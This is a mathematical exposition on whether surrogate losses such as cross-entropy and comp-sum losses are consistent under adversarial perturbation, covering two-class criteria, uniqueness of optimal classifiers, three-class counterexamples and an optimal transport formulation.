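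The theorem also implies that the worst-case loss at each original input approaches the loss at its moved copy, outside a set of inputs whose probability tends to zero. Suppose the model labels the moved copy correctly, with α above c. The loss there is below φ(0) by a fixed amount, so eventually the worst-case loss at the original input is below φ(0) too. Every point within the attacker's reach then has a positive α, so the attacker fails. The adversarial error therefore converges to the ordinary error on the moved data, which is the lowest adversarial error any model can have. Without the band around zero, a moved copy could score barely on the correct side while a neighbouring point scored barely on the wrong side, as happens with hₙ.

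No convex loss is adversarially consistent. Convexity gives ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ≥ φ(0) for every α, so the two sides of the criterion are equal. Meunier and colleagues first proved this for the set of all measurable functions. Bao and colleagues had already shown that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models under attack, and Awasthi and colleagues extended the negative result to supremum-based convex losses on generalized linear models and networks with one hidden layer. Without an attacker, a convex loss is consistent for two classes if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses meet that condition but are not adversarially consistent.

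A nonconvex loss can still fail the criterion. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^α) satisfies φ(α) + φ(−α) = 1 for every α, so both sides of the criterion equal 1/2 and the loss fails. Shifting it by one unit, to 1/(1 + e^(α−1)), raises the loss at a tie to 0.73, while the conditional risk at even odds still approaches 1/2 for large scores, so the shifted loss passes. Meunier and colleagues had proved that shifted losses of this type are calibrated and conjectured that they are consistent, and Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed the conjecture. The clipped margin loss also passes.

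Awasthi and colleagues stated in 2021 that no continuous surrogate is consistent under attack without assumptions on the distribution, which seems to rule out these examples. They work mainly with restricted sets of functions, such as linear models with weights of norm one, and count a zero score as an error for both labels. Frank and Niles-Weed allow all measurable functions and assign a zero score to one class. These differences probably explain the conflict.

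### Comp-sum losses and the threshold at τ = 2

The criterion can be applied to the whole comp-sum family. With two classes, the comp-sum loss of Mao and colleagues is Φ^τ(e^(−α)), which meets all of Frank and Niles-Weed's assumptions. If s is the softmax probability of class 1 and τ is not 1, the conditional risk at even odds is

( 1 − ½[ s^(τ−1) + (1 − s)^(τ−1) ] ) / (τ − 1).

For τ between 1 and 2, the exponent τ − 1 lies between 0 and 1, so the bracket is concave in s and largest at s = 1/2. The tie therefore has the lowest risk, and the loss fails. The same happens for τ below 1 and for cross-entropy, where the loss is a convex function of s. At τ = 2, the bracket equals 1 for every s, so all scores have the same risk, and the loss fails because the criterion requires a strict inequality. For τ above 2, the bracket is convex and largest at s = 0 and s = 1, so a confident prediction of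 either class has a lower risk than a tie.

| τ | Loss | Lowest conditional risk at even odds | Loss at a tie | Adversarially consistent for two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | sum-exponential | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| 1.5 | generalized cross-entropy | 0.586 | 0.586 | no |
| 2 | mean absolute error | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| 2.5 | (no standard name) | 0.333 | 0.431 | yes |
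| 3 | (no standard name) | 0.25 | 0.375 | yes |

The theorem about convex losses covers only the rows with τ ≤ 1. For larger τ the loss is bounded, so it cannot be convex in α. With two classes, mean absolute error is the unshifted sigmoid loss.

On the same-ball distribution at τ = 3, a model that confidently predicts class 1 everywhere has loss 0 on half of the data and 0.5 on the other half, for an average of 0.25. A model that is mixed at every input has an average loss of at least 0.375. Nearly tied models such as hₙ are therefore at least 0.125 above the minimum, so a sequence of them no longer approaches it.

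The negative half of the result extends to K classes without using the theorem. Under hₙ, every comp-sum loss tends to Φ^τ(1), its value at a two-way tie. Moving softmax probability from the absent classes to classes 1 and 2 lowers the conditional risk, so the lowest risk occurs in the limit s₁ + s₂ = 1, where the two-class calculation applies. For every τ from 0 to 2, that lowest risk is also Φ^τ(1), so all these losses fail for every K ≥ 2. The positive half does not extend in the same way, because with three or more classes a τ just above 2 is not enough for consistency.

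Satisfying the criterion makes a loss harder to optimise. On an example where the correct label has probability 0.01, the gradient at τ = 3 is a hundred times smaller than the gradient under mean absolute error, which is already tiny. Gradient descent would therefore probably work poorly with τ = 3 on a problem with many classes.

### How unusual the distribution is

No photograph collection looks like the same-ball example, whose two classes have identical inputs and could not be told apart even without an attack. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, objects that the earlier papers had a counterexample "only for a single, atypical distribution". One counterexample is enough to disprove consistency, which must hold for all distributions, but a developer cares about the data at hand.

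The same failure can occur when the ball is only a small part of a larger distribution. Suppose a tenth of the data lies on the ball and the rest lies more than 3γ from its centre. The attacker cannot move points from both parts to a common point, so a model can behave like hₙ near the ball and nearly optimally elsewhere. The excess adversarial error is then a tenth of 1/2, or 0.05, even as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum.

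In practice, the failure doesn't require exactly even odds either. If class 1 has probability 0.51 and class 2 has probability 0.49 on the same ball, adversarial cross-entropy is consistent, because any input that is mixed or has the wrong prediction has an excess surrogate risk of at least 0.0002. But hₙ still has adversarial error 1, against an optimum of 0.49, while its surrogate risk comes within about 0.0002 of the minimum. The best general guarantee for this distribution is that the excess adversarial error is at most about 2,550 times the excess surrogate risk. Guaranteeing an excess error below 0.05 would therefore require an excess adversarial cross-entropy of about 0.00002, which is far beyond the precision of ordinary training.

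However, inconsistency means only that some sequence of models approaches the minimum loss without approaching the minimum adversarial error, and gradient descent might not follow that sequence. On the same ball, a model that is mixed everywhere, with a score difference of d between classes 1 and 2, has an excess loss of about d/2. A model with the same difference that predicts one class everywhere has an excess loss of about d²/8. For d = 0.01, these are 0.005 and 0.0000125. The harmless models are much closer to the minimum, so an optimiser that gets very close to it may well end up with one of them, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

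Frank shows that if the data have a probability density, a two-class loss that fails the criterion, such as any convex loss, is still consistent for a given distribution exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique in a suitable sense. On the same ball this classifier is not unique, because always predicting class 1 and always predicting class 2 are equally good. It is also not unique for a more ordinary distribution, two overlapping bell curves of equal width whose centres lie no more than 2γ apart.

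## Distributions on which adversarial cross-entropy succeeds

Adversarial cross-entropy fails in the same-ball example because the attacker can move two classes to the same points with equal probability. When the classes are too far apart for this, adversarial cross-entropy is consistent for any number of classes. When they overlap, researchers know an exact condition for consistency only in the two-class case.

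### Classes more than 2γ apart

Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least D apart, with D larger than 2γ. Let d(x,y) be the distance from x to the nearest possible input of class y, and give class y the score −c·d(x,y) for some positive c. An attacker who starts from an input of class y ends at most γ away from class y and at least D − γ away from every other class. The correct score therefore leads all others by at least c(D − 2γ), and the worst-case loss is at most

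log( 1 + (K − 1)e^(−c(D−2γ)) ).

This tends to zero as c grows, so the lowest adversarial cross-entropy is zero. The lowest adversarial error is also zero, because the model makes no errors under attack.

The adversarial error of any model is at most its adversarial cross-entropy divided by log 2. With both minima at zero, this earlier inequality becomes a bound on the excess error:

A(h) ≤ S(h) / log 2 ≈ 1.44 S(h).

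A model with an adversarial cross-entropy of 0.07 has an adversarial error of at most about 0.10. The bound is 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44 times the loss, without the square root that appears for general data. This factor cannot be improved, since a model that scores the correct label just below one other label and the rest very low has a loss near log 2 and an error of 1. For the other comp-sum losses, the loss at softmax probability 1/2 replaces log 2, giving a factor of 1 for τ = 0, 1.71 for τ = 1.5 and 2 for mean absolute error.

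For two classes, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* gives the same result for any continuous, non-increasing loss φ that tends to zero and has φ(0) > 0. If the lowest adversarial error is zero, the excess adversarial error is at most the excess surrogate risk divided by φ(0), which is log 2 for cross-entropy.

Awasthi and colleagues warn that minimising a surrogate that is not calibrated or consistent can give bad solutions even when the lowest possible error is zero. They study restricted model sets, whereas the bound above is useful only if the model set can bring the loss close to zero. Suppose 80% of the data are of class 1 at x = 1 and 20% are of class 2 at x = −1, with γ = 0.5. Every available model gives class 1 the score x + b and class 2 the score 0. With b = 0, the model has zero adversarial error and an adversarial cross-entropy of 0.47. The cross-entropy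 is lowest, at 0.35, when b ≈ 1.13, but that model labels x = −1 as class 1 and has an adversarial error of 0.2. If the slope can also vary, the loss can go to zero, and the adversarial error then goes to zero too.

Mislabelled data do less harm when the data fall into regions more than 2γ apart, the label probabilities are constant within each region, and the most likely label in each region leads the next by at least β. A model can then use each region's best scores throughout the region and within γ of it. The attacker cannot change any score, so the model minimizes the conditional risk at every input simultaneously and the minimizability gap is zero.

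Now take a model that lets the attacker move x to a point x′ where the prediction is not the region's most likely label. The worst-case conditional risk at x is at least the ordinary conditional risk at x′. By step 4 of the comp-sum proof, the latter exceeds the minimum by at least β²/2. Such an input adds at most 1 to the excess error, so for any number of classes

excess adversarial error ≤ (2/β²) × excess adversarial cross-entropy.

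If a random 1% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, β is about 0.99 and the factor is about 2.

### Whether image classes lie that far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class in CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet (photographs). They defined distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is about 0.031.

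| Dataset | Usual radius γ | 2γ | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance exceeds 2γ, and the CIFAR-10 distance is more than three times 2γ. The SVHN distance leaves out three of the 73,257 training examples: two copies of one image with conflicting labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has a handful of similar cases.

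Later papers agree but add little. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also treats image datasets as separated, on the ground that the distances exceed the size of the attack. *OCCAM* (2024) finds that images from the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet are typically a non-zero distance apart in the features that trained networks extract. It does not compare those distances with an attack radius, and feature distances do not show how far apart the images are in pixels.

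These distances are between collected pictures, but the condition concerns every picture the distribution can generate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that close pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. The absence of close pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sample in many dimensions can look separated even when the classes have the same distribution. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. If every picture were uniform random noise with a random label, two pictures would lie within 0.063 of each other with probability of about 0.12 to the power 3,072. No such pair would appear in a dataset, yet no classifier could do better than guessing.

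A better reason to expect a low minimum adversarial error is that people can usually still recognise an attacked picture. A careful human labeller is then a classifier whose error under attack is close to its ordinary error, and the minimum can't be higher than the labeller's error under attack.

A low adversarial error also limits the minimum of adversarial cross-entropy, whether or not the classes are separated. If some classifier has adversarial error a, give its predicted label the softmax probability 1 − a everywhere and split the remainder evenly among the other labels. The worst-case loss is −log(1 − a) where the attacker fails and −log(a/(K − 1)) where the attacker succeeds. The average is

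−(1 − a) log(1 − a) − a log a + a log(K − 1).

With ten classes and a = 0.01, this is 0.078. Dividing by log 2 gives an upper bound of about 0.11 on the adversarial error of any model whose loss is close to the minimum. The bound rises to 0.29 at a = 0.03 and soon stops being useful for larger a.

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) cites 71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, compared with more than 99% for the best network without an attacker. An error of 29% means an average adversarial cross-entropy of at least 0.20 on the test pictures. The minimum is zero if the classes are separated, and at most 0.078 if some classifier reaches an adversarial error of 1%. In either case the network is far above the minimum, so the inconsistency of the loss can't be the cause of the low accuracy. The remaining possibilities are that the training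 set is too small to determine the scores around new pictures, the network cannot represent a good enough function, or the optimiser fails to find it.

The evidence points mainly to poor generalization. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training and two related methods have large gaps between training and test accuracy, both with and without an attack. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gaps for the two related methods. Yang and colleagues also constructed networks that are both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, so the architecture does not seem to be the limit on those datasets.

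### Two overlapping classes

A two-class classifier can be represented by the set A of inputs that it labels class 1. Adversarial Bayes classifiers are seldom strictly unique, because one can often relabel some inputs without changing the adversarial risk. Frank calls two of them, A₁ and A₂, equivalent up to degeneracy if every set that contains A₁ ∩ A₂ and lies inside A₁ ∪ A₂ is also optimal. The adversarial Bayes classifier for a distribution is unique up to degeneracy if all the optimal classifiers are equivalent in this way.

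One of Frank's examples has inputs on the line from −1 to 1. Class 2 has density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, and class 1 has density 3/5 on the rest. At γ = 1/6, labelling everything class 1 is optimal, with an error of 0.1. Relabelling any part of the interval from −1/12 to 1/12 as class 2 leaves the error unchanged. Class 1 inputs are more than γ away from this interval, so the attacker cannot push them into it. The interval is shorter than 2γ, so the attacker can push every class 2 input out of it. This distribution has infinitely many optimal classifiers, all equivalent up to degeneracy.

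When two equally common classes follow bell curves of the same width with centres at most 2γ apart, labelling everything class 1 and labelling everything class 2 are both optimal. A classifier between these two, which labels a single point class 1 and all others class 2, is worse than either because the attacker can move nearby class 2 examples to that point.

For data with a density, the condition in Frank's theorem is uniqueness up to degeneracy. Two-class cross-entropy and the other comp-sum losses with τ from 0 to 2 fail the two-class criterion, so each is adversarially consistent for such data exactly when this condition holds.

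The proof again uses the hardest version of the data, in which the attacker has already moved the inputs. Uniqueness up to degeneracy holds exactly when the moved inputs at which both classes are equally likely have total probability zero. At any other moved input, near-optimal cross-entropy requires a score clearly on one side of zero, so Frank and Niles-Weed's argument about moved copies works for all but a vanishing share of the inputs. If the equally likely case has positive probability, nearly tied scores there can bring the loss to its minimum while the attacker causes additional errors, as in the same-ball example.

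For one-dimensional data, Frank finds the optimal classifiers by solving for their boundary points. At a boundary with class 1 on the right, the density of class 1 at distance γ to the right of the boundary must equal the density of class 2 at distance γ to the left. The results for four distributions, stated in terms of consistency, are as follows.

| Distribution | Radii at which cross-entropy is adversarially consistent |
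|---|---|
| Equally common bell curves of the same width, centres a distance m apart | γ < m/2 |
| Equally common bell curves with the same centre and different widths | every γ |
| Densities (1 − x)/3 for class 1 and (1 + x)/6 for class 2, between −1 and 1 | every γ except about 0.22 |
| Uniform inputs between −1 and 1, with class 1 at probability 1/4 left of zero and 3/4 right of it | no γ above zero |

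The odds in the last distribution are three to one at every input, but at γ = 0.1 the attacker can make them exactly even for 15% of the data. The attacker moves class 1 inputs from between 0 and 0.2 to the left by 0.1, and class 2 inputs from between −0.2 and 0 to the right by 0.1. Both groups land between −0.1 and 0.1 in equal numbers.

Any threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 is then optimal, with an adversarial error of 0.325. A model that uses the threshold 0.1 but also labels the single point −0.1 as class 1 has an adversarial error of 0.40. If its score difference is ±1/n between −0.1 and 0.1 and ±0.88 (the log-odds of the moved data) outside, its adversarial cross-entropy tends to the minimum, 0.619, as n grows, but its adversarial error stays at 0.40.

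Frank hopes that uniqueness holds at small radii whenever the data are regular enough and the optimal classifier without an attacker is unique, but this is unproved. Nobody has a general method for checking uniqueness in more than one dimension, so the condition cannot yet be tested on images. Images with integer pixel values also have no density, but half of the theorem does not require one. If some worst-case perturbed distribution of the data gives zero probability to points where the two classes are equally likely, then every loss that is consistent without an attacker is also adversarially consistent.

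### How fast the error falls for two classes

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* turns these conditions into rates. Suppose that in some hardest version of the data, the probability of class 1 differs from 1/2 by at least a at every input. This is Massart's noise condition, applied to the moved data. For cross-entropy the excess adversarial error is then at most the excess adversarial cross-entropy times

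2.62 / ( log 2 − E(½ − a) ), where E(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

| a | Factor | Excess cross-entropy that guarantees an excess error below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no errors possible under attack) | 1.44, from the separate bound for this case | 0.035 |
| 0.4 | 7.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 130 | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 13,000 | 0.000004 |

The constant (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.62 comes from balancing two ways an attack can succeed even though the model labels the moved copy of an input correctly. Let G be the denominator in the formula.

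1. If the moved copy has a comfortable score, its loss is well below log 2. The worst-case loss at the original input is at least log 2, so the two differ by a fixed share of G.
2. If the moved copy has a score close to zero, its conditional risk is well above the minimum, because the odds there are not close to even. The excess is the remaining share of G.

The proof splits into two cases at the point where the shares are 0.38 and 0.62. The first case gives a factor of 1/0.38, and the second gives 1/0.62 plus 1 for the ordinary error at the moved copy. Both factors are about 2.62.

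The noise condition must hold after the attack. The uniform distribution in the last row of the earlier table satisfies it with a = 0.25 before the attack, but cross-entropy still fails on it. Moving the two halves apart until the gap is at least 2γ stops the attacker from mixing them. The original data is then the hardest version of the data, and the general bound has a factor of 20. The direct argument for separated regions gives a factor of 8 for the same data, since β = 1/2, so the general constant is not the best one here.

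In many distributions the odds pass continuously through even, as they do halfway between two bell curves. No positive a then exists, but the classifier can still be unique. The paper's bound for this case depends on how much of the moved data lies near even odds. For cross-entropy and two equal bell curves whose centres are more than 2γ apart, the bound shrinks roughly as the fourth root of the excess loss, compared with the square root without an attacker.

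The constants are also large. For curves of width 1 with centres 1.2 apart and γ = 0.1, the bound is vacuous unless the excess adversarial cross-entropy is below about 10⁻⁸. The paper leaves open whether its bounds are the best possible, and it describes some of the constants as artefacts of the proof.

Losses that satisfy Frank and Niles-Weed's criterion need no assumption about the data. For the clipped margin loss, the general theorem gives a factor of 5.2 for every two-class distribution, and the paper quotes a sharper factor of 1.

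Convex losses also do better if the developer can choose the threshold after training instead of always using zero. The paper credits Li and Telgarsky (2023) with a bound of this kind. In the uniform example, raising the threshold from zero to just above 1/n removes the stray point at −0.1 and restores the optimal error of 0.325.

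## Why the two-class theorem does not extend to three classes

For two classes whose data have a density, Frank proved that adversarial cross-entropy is consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. A counterexample with only three inputs shows that uniqueness no longer guarantees consistency when there are three classes.

### Three classes that overlap in pairs

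Three inputs, one from each class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1.9γ in Euclidean distance. Class 1 has probability 0.4 and classes 2 and 3 have probability 0.3 each. There is no label noise, so without an attacker a model can label every input correctly.

The attacker can move an input anywhere in the ball of radius γ around it. Any two corners are less than 2γ apart, so their balls overlap. The centre of the triangle is 1.9γ/√3 ≈ 1.10γ from each corner, and every other point is farther than that from at least one corner, so no point lies in all three balls.

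A classifier protects a class if it gives the correct label throughout that class's ball. A classifier that protects class 1 must predict class 1 where that ball overlaps the other two, so it protects neither of the other classes. No classifier can protect two classes, so the best one protects class 1 and has adversarial error 0.6. Every classifier with error 0.6 predicts class 1 throughout that ball, so the best classifier is unique there. Its labels elsewhere don't affect the error, because attacks on classes 2 and 3 succeed anyway.

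For the adversarial cross-entropy, let q₁ be the lowest softmax probability that the model gives class 1 anywhere in the ball of the class 1 input, and define q₂ and q₃ in the same way. The loss is

−( 0.4 log q₁ + 0.3 log q₂ + 0.3 log q₃ ).

In the overlap of balls 1 and 2, the probabilities of classes 1 and 2 are at least q₁ and q₂, and they cannot add up to more than 1. So q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1, and the same holds for the other two pairs. The sum in the brackets can be split by pairs:

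0.2 log(q₁q₂) + 0.2 log(q₁q₃) + 0.1 log(q₂q₃).

As in the same-ball example, each product is at most 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only if both probabilities are 1/2, so the expression is at most 0.5 × log(1/4) = −log 2. The lowest adversarial cross-entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.693, and a model approaches it only if q₁, q₂ and q₃ all tend to 1/2, which means a tie in every overlap.

A tiny difference in scores then decides the prediction in each overlap. Consider the following model, for a large number n.

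| Region | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Score of class 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of balls 1 and 2 | 1/n | 0 | −n | 1 |
| Overlap of balls 2 and 3 | −n | 1/n | 0 | 2 |
| Overlap of balls 3 and 1 | 0 | −n | 1/n | 3 |

In the rest of each ball, the model gives that ball's class the score 0 and the others −n. The predictions run in a cycle, so each class is misclassified in one of its overlaps and the adversarial error is 1. The worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(1/n) + e^(−n)) for every input, which tends to log 2. At n = 100 the loss is 0.698, which is 0.005 above its minimum, while the error is 0.4 above its minimum. The three overlaps do not touch, so a continuous function, such as a neural network, can behave this way too.

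The loss of models that protect class 1 also approaches log 2. If class 1 leads by a small d in both of its overlaps, the excess loss is about 0.1d, compared with about 0.5d for the cycle. On the same-ball distribution, a harmless lead added only d²/8 to the loss. Here every lead adds an amount proportional to its size, so minimizing the loss pushes the scores back to a tie whichever class leads. If training broke each tie at random, the model would protect class 1, class 2, class 3 or nothing with probability 1/4 each, and the average error would be (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 1)/4 = 0.75. A model that ignores the input and always gives the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has error 0.6, but its cross-entropy is 1.089, above log 2, so training moves away from it.

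The pair weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 are each 1/2 minus the probability of the class left out, so the same argument works whenever all three classes have probability below 1/2. With two conflicting inputs, the failure occurs only when the probabilities are exactly equal. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the loss is lowest at q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.4, and a model close to that minimum protects class 1.

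Frank's theorem assumes that the data have a density, which a distribution on three points lacks. The example can be given a density by replacing each point with a disc of radius 0.01γ and spreading the class's probability evenly over it. Inputs from different discs are at most 1.92γ apart, so their balls still overlap. A point within reach of all three discs would have to lie within 1.01γ of all three corners, and no such point exists. The pair inequality holds for every choice of inputs from two discs, so the minimum is still log 2, and the cyclic model's loss still approaches it with error 1.

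The best classifier is also unique. No classifier can protect inputs from two different discs, because the balls around those inputs overlap and a point in the overlap would need two labels. The lowest error is therefore 0.6, and only classifiers that protect almost all of the class 1 disc reach it. Frank defined uniqueness up to degeneracy for two classes. The natural extension to three classes requires that, given two optimal classifiers, any classifier that always agrees with at least one of them is also optimal. The three discs satisfy this condition, yet adversarial cross-entropy is not consistent for them.

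### What two classes have that three lack

A probabilistic classifier assigns probabilities to the labels at each point and draws its answer at random after the attacker has moved the input. In the triangle, a classifier that tosses a fair coin between the two competing labels in every overlap is right half the time for every class, so its adversarial error is 0.5. No deterministic classifier gets below 0.6. The pair weights prove that 0.5 is optimal, because

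0.4q₁ + 0.3q₂ + 0.3q₃ = 0.2(q₁ + q₂) + 0.2(q₁ + q₃) + 0.1(q₂ + q₃) ≤ 0.5.

With two classes, randomness never lowers the error. Any probabilistic classifier can be made deterministic by choosing a threshold t between 0 and 1 and predicting class 1 wherever its probability is at least t, and class 2 everywhere else. A class 1 input is then safe if its guaranteed probability q is at least t, and a class 2 input is safe if its q is above 1 − t. Each input is therefore safe for a share q of the thresholds, so the average error over all thresholds is no higher than that of the probabilistic classifier, and at least one threshold does as well as the average. *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) proves that if the probabilistic classifier is optimal, almost every threshold gives an optimal deterministic one. It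 adds that the deterministic and probabilistic problems may not be equivalent for more than two classes.

One can also draw this as a graph, with a dot for each input and a line between any two inputs of different classes whose balls overlap. A deterministic classifier can protect any set of dots with no lines between them. With two classes, every line joins class 1 to class 2, so the graph is bipartite, and the best fractional solution on a bipartite graph is never better than the best whole-number one. A triangle is the smallest graph without this property. When three or more balls share a point, lines between pairs no longer describe the conflict fully, and one needs a hypergraph, whose edges can join more than two dots. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) used a conflict hypergraph to characterise the lowest multiclass adversarial error.

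The gap between 0.5 and 0.6 also breaks Frank and Niles-Weed's consistency proof, which requires the lowest adversarial error to equal the lowest ordinary error on the moved data. In the triangle, the strongest attack moves probability mass 0.2 from each of classes 1 and 2 to their overlap, 0.2 from each of classes 1 and 3 to theirs, and 0.1 from each of classes 2 and 3 to theirs. Each moved input is then equally likely to come from either of two classes, so the lowest ordinary error is 0.5, and no deterministic classifier has an error that low under attack.

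### A failure without ties

Adversarial cross-entropy can also fail with three classes when the best label is never tied with another. Suppose the triangle's side shrinks to 1.5γ and the probabilities stay the same. The centre is now 0.87γ from each corner, so all three balls share a region. The constraint in that region is q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1, and the loss reaches its minimum of 1.089 at q₁ = 0.4, q₂ = q₃ = 0.3. The lowest adversarial error is 0.6 for both deterministic and probabilistic classifiers. A model with the following softmax probabilities attains the minimum loss.

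| Region | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In balls 1 and 2 but not in ball 3 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Everywhere else | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |

The probability of class 1 never falls below 0.4, and classes 2 and 3 each have probability at least 0.3 throughout their respective balls. All three worst-case losses are at their optimal values, yet the adversarial error is 1. The attacker moves a class 1 input into the region where the model predicts class 2, and inputs of classes 2 and 3 are misclassified where the model predicts class 1.

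With two classes this cannot happen, because the prediction is correct when the cross-entropy is below log 2 and wrong when it is above. With three classes, a correct label with probability 0.4 is predicted when the other two have 0.3 each, but not when they have 0.59 and 0.01, although the loss is the same. Frank and Niles-Weed's proof relies on the two-class property. Unlike in the same-ball example, some models that attain the exact minimum have the worst possible error, and their scores are finite.

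A larger comp-sum parameter τ fixes this example. The optimal q₁ rises from 0.40 at τ = 1 to 0.47 at τ = 1.5 and passes 1/2 at τ ≈ 1.58. Above that value, a model whose loss is close to the minimum must predict class 1 throughout the ball. The required τ approaches 2 as the class probabilities become closer to equal.

The distinction between the two triangles matters for images, where attacks are usually limited in how much they can change each pixel. The attack region is then a box. If each pair of three boxes overlaps, all three share a point, because the same is true of three intervals along each pixel. The 1.9γ triangle therefore cannot occur with pixel limits, but the failure without ties can.

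Under pixel limits, a probabilistic classifier can still beat a deterministic one once there are five inputs. In one example, the inputs are the corners of a regular pentagon, each 1.5γ from the centre, in a plane given by two pixel values, with one corner at the top. Neighbouring corners differ by at most 1.77γ in either pixel, so their boxes overlap, while all other pairs differ by at least 2.3γ in one pixel and have separate boxes. The corners are labelled 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3 in order, with probability 0.2 each. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five inputs, for an error of 0.6, while a probabilistic one can reach 0.5. Adversarial cross-entropy is again lowest when every overlap is an even tie, and breaking the ties in a cycle gives an error of 1.

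### The threshold grows with the number of classes

The two-class criterion accepts every comp-sum loss with τ above 2. More classes demand a larger τ. Take K equally likely classes with one input each, such that every two balls overlap and no three do. In straight-line distance, K points at equal distances between 1.74γ and 2γ have this property, and they exist in any space with at least K − 1 dimensions. In terms of the guaranteed probabilities, the adversarial comp-sum loss is

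( 1 − (1/K) Σᵢ qᵢ^(τ−1) ) / (τ − 1),

so the best model makes the sum as large as possible. At most one of the qᵢ can exceed 1/2. If that one equals t, the others are at most 1 − t, and the sum is at most

t^(τ−1) + (K − 1)(1 − t)^(τ−1), with t between 1/2 and 1.

For τ of 2 or more, this function is convex in t, so its largest value is at one of the two ends. Ties everywhere (t = 1/2) give K/2^(τ−1), and confident protection of one class (t = 1) gives 1. Ties are at least as good whenever 2^(τ−1) ≤ K. For τ between 1 and 2 they are always best, and the same holds for smaller τ, where the loss penalises low probabilities even more. Breaking the ties so that every class loses at least once gives an error of 1, against an optimum of 1 − 1/K. A comp-sum loss can therefore be adversarially consistent for K classes only if

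τ > 1 + log₂ K.

The last column of the table gives the size of the gradient with respect to the correct class's score when the network starts with equal probabilities on all classes, which is s^(τ−1)(1 − s) with s = 1/K.

| Classes K | τ must exceed | Gradient at the start, for τ at that value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.58 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 4.32 | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 7.64 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

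With a hundred classes, gradient descent could not start from equal probabilities. Crossing the threshold is only a necessary condition, since it removes the failure on this one family of distributions. The worst excess error here is 1/K, which shrinks as K grows and is 0.1 for ten classes. Under pixel limits, the same comparison of ties with the best deterministic solution, applied to the ring of five inputs, rules out every τ up to 1 + log₂ 2.5 ≈ 2.32 for three classes.

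### What optimal transport adds

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest cost. It gives an exact account of the multiclass problem for probabilistic classifiers. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, start from the attacker's side. The attacker moves the mass of each class, by at most γ in the standard case. Let λ be the smallest distribution of mass that covers every moved class, so that at each place λ equals the mass of the largest class there. The total of λ is then the share of the moved data that the best classifier gets right. García Trillos and colleagues prove that

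lowest adversarial error of a probabilistic classifier = 1 − the smallest total of λ the attacker can achieve.

The attacker's task is called a generalized barycenter problem because λ acts as a kind of average of the classes. In the 1.9γ triangle, λ has mass 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 in the three overlaps, for a total of 0.5.

In an equivalent version, the attacker sorts the data into groups. Each group has at most one input per class, and all its members can reach a common point. The attacker minimizes the total mass of the groups, counting each group's mass once however many members it has. This is a multimarginal transport problem, which couples K distributions at once instead of two. García Trillos and colleagues point out that the attacker should not always put all K classes into a group, even where possible. Suppose three inputs of different classes share a reachable point, and each also has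 a partner of another class that overlaps with nothing else. If all six inputs are equally common, grouping the first three together leaves four groups and an error of 1/3, while pairing each with its partner leaves three groups and an error of 1/2.

The classifier's problem is the dual. It maximises the average of guaranteed probabilities such as q₁, q₂ and q₃, which must sum to at most 1 over any set of inputs of different classes that share a reachable point. One can construct an optimal probabilistic classifier and an optimal attack from a solution. García Trillos and colleagues warn that standard algorithms may require too much computation with more than four classes.

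In their 2023 paper, García Trillos and colleagues prove that an optimal probabilistic classifier exists for any number of classes, under mild conditions on the space of inputs. Part of the difficulty is that a supremum over a closed ball can produce a function that the usual theory of integration doesn't cover. They also show that closed balls and open balls, which exclude their boundary, give the same lowest error for all but countably many radii. For example, if two equally common inputs of different classes are exactly 2γ apart, the lowest error at radius γ is 1/2 with closed balls and 0 with open ones. One technique from the two-class literature did not carry over easily because it adjusts the probability of each class separately, and with more than two classes the adjusted probabilities could add up to more than 1.

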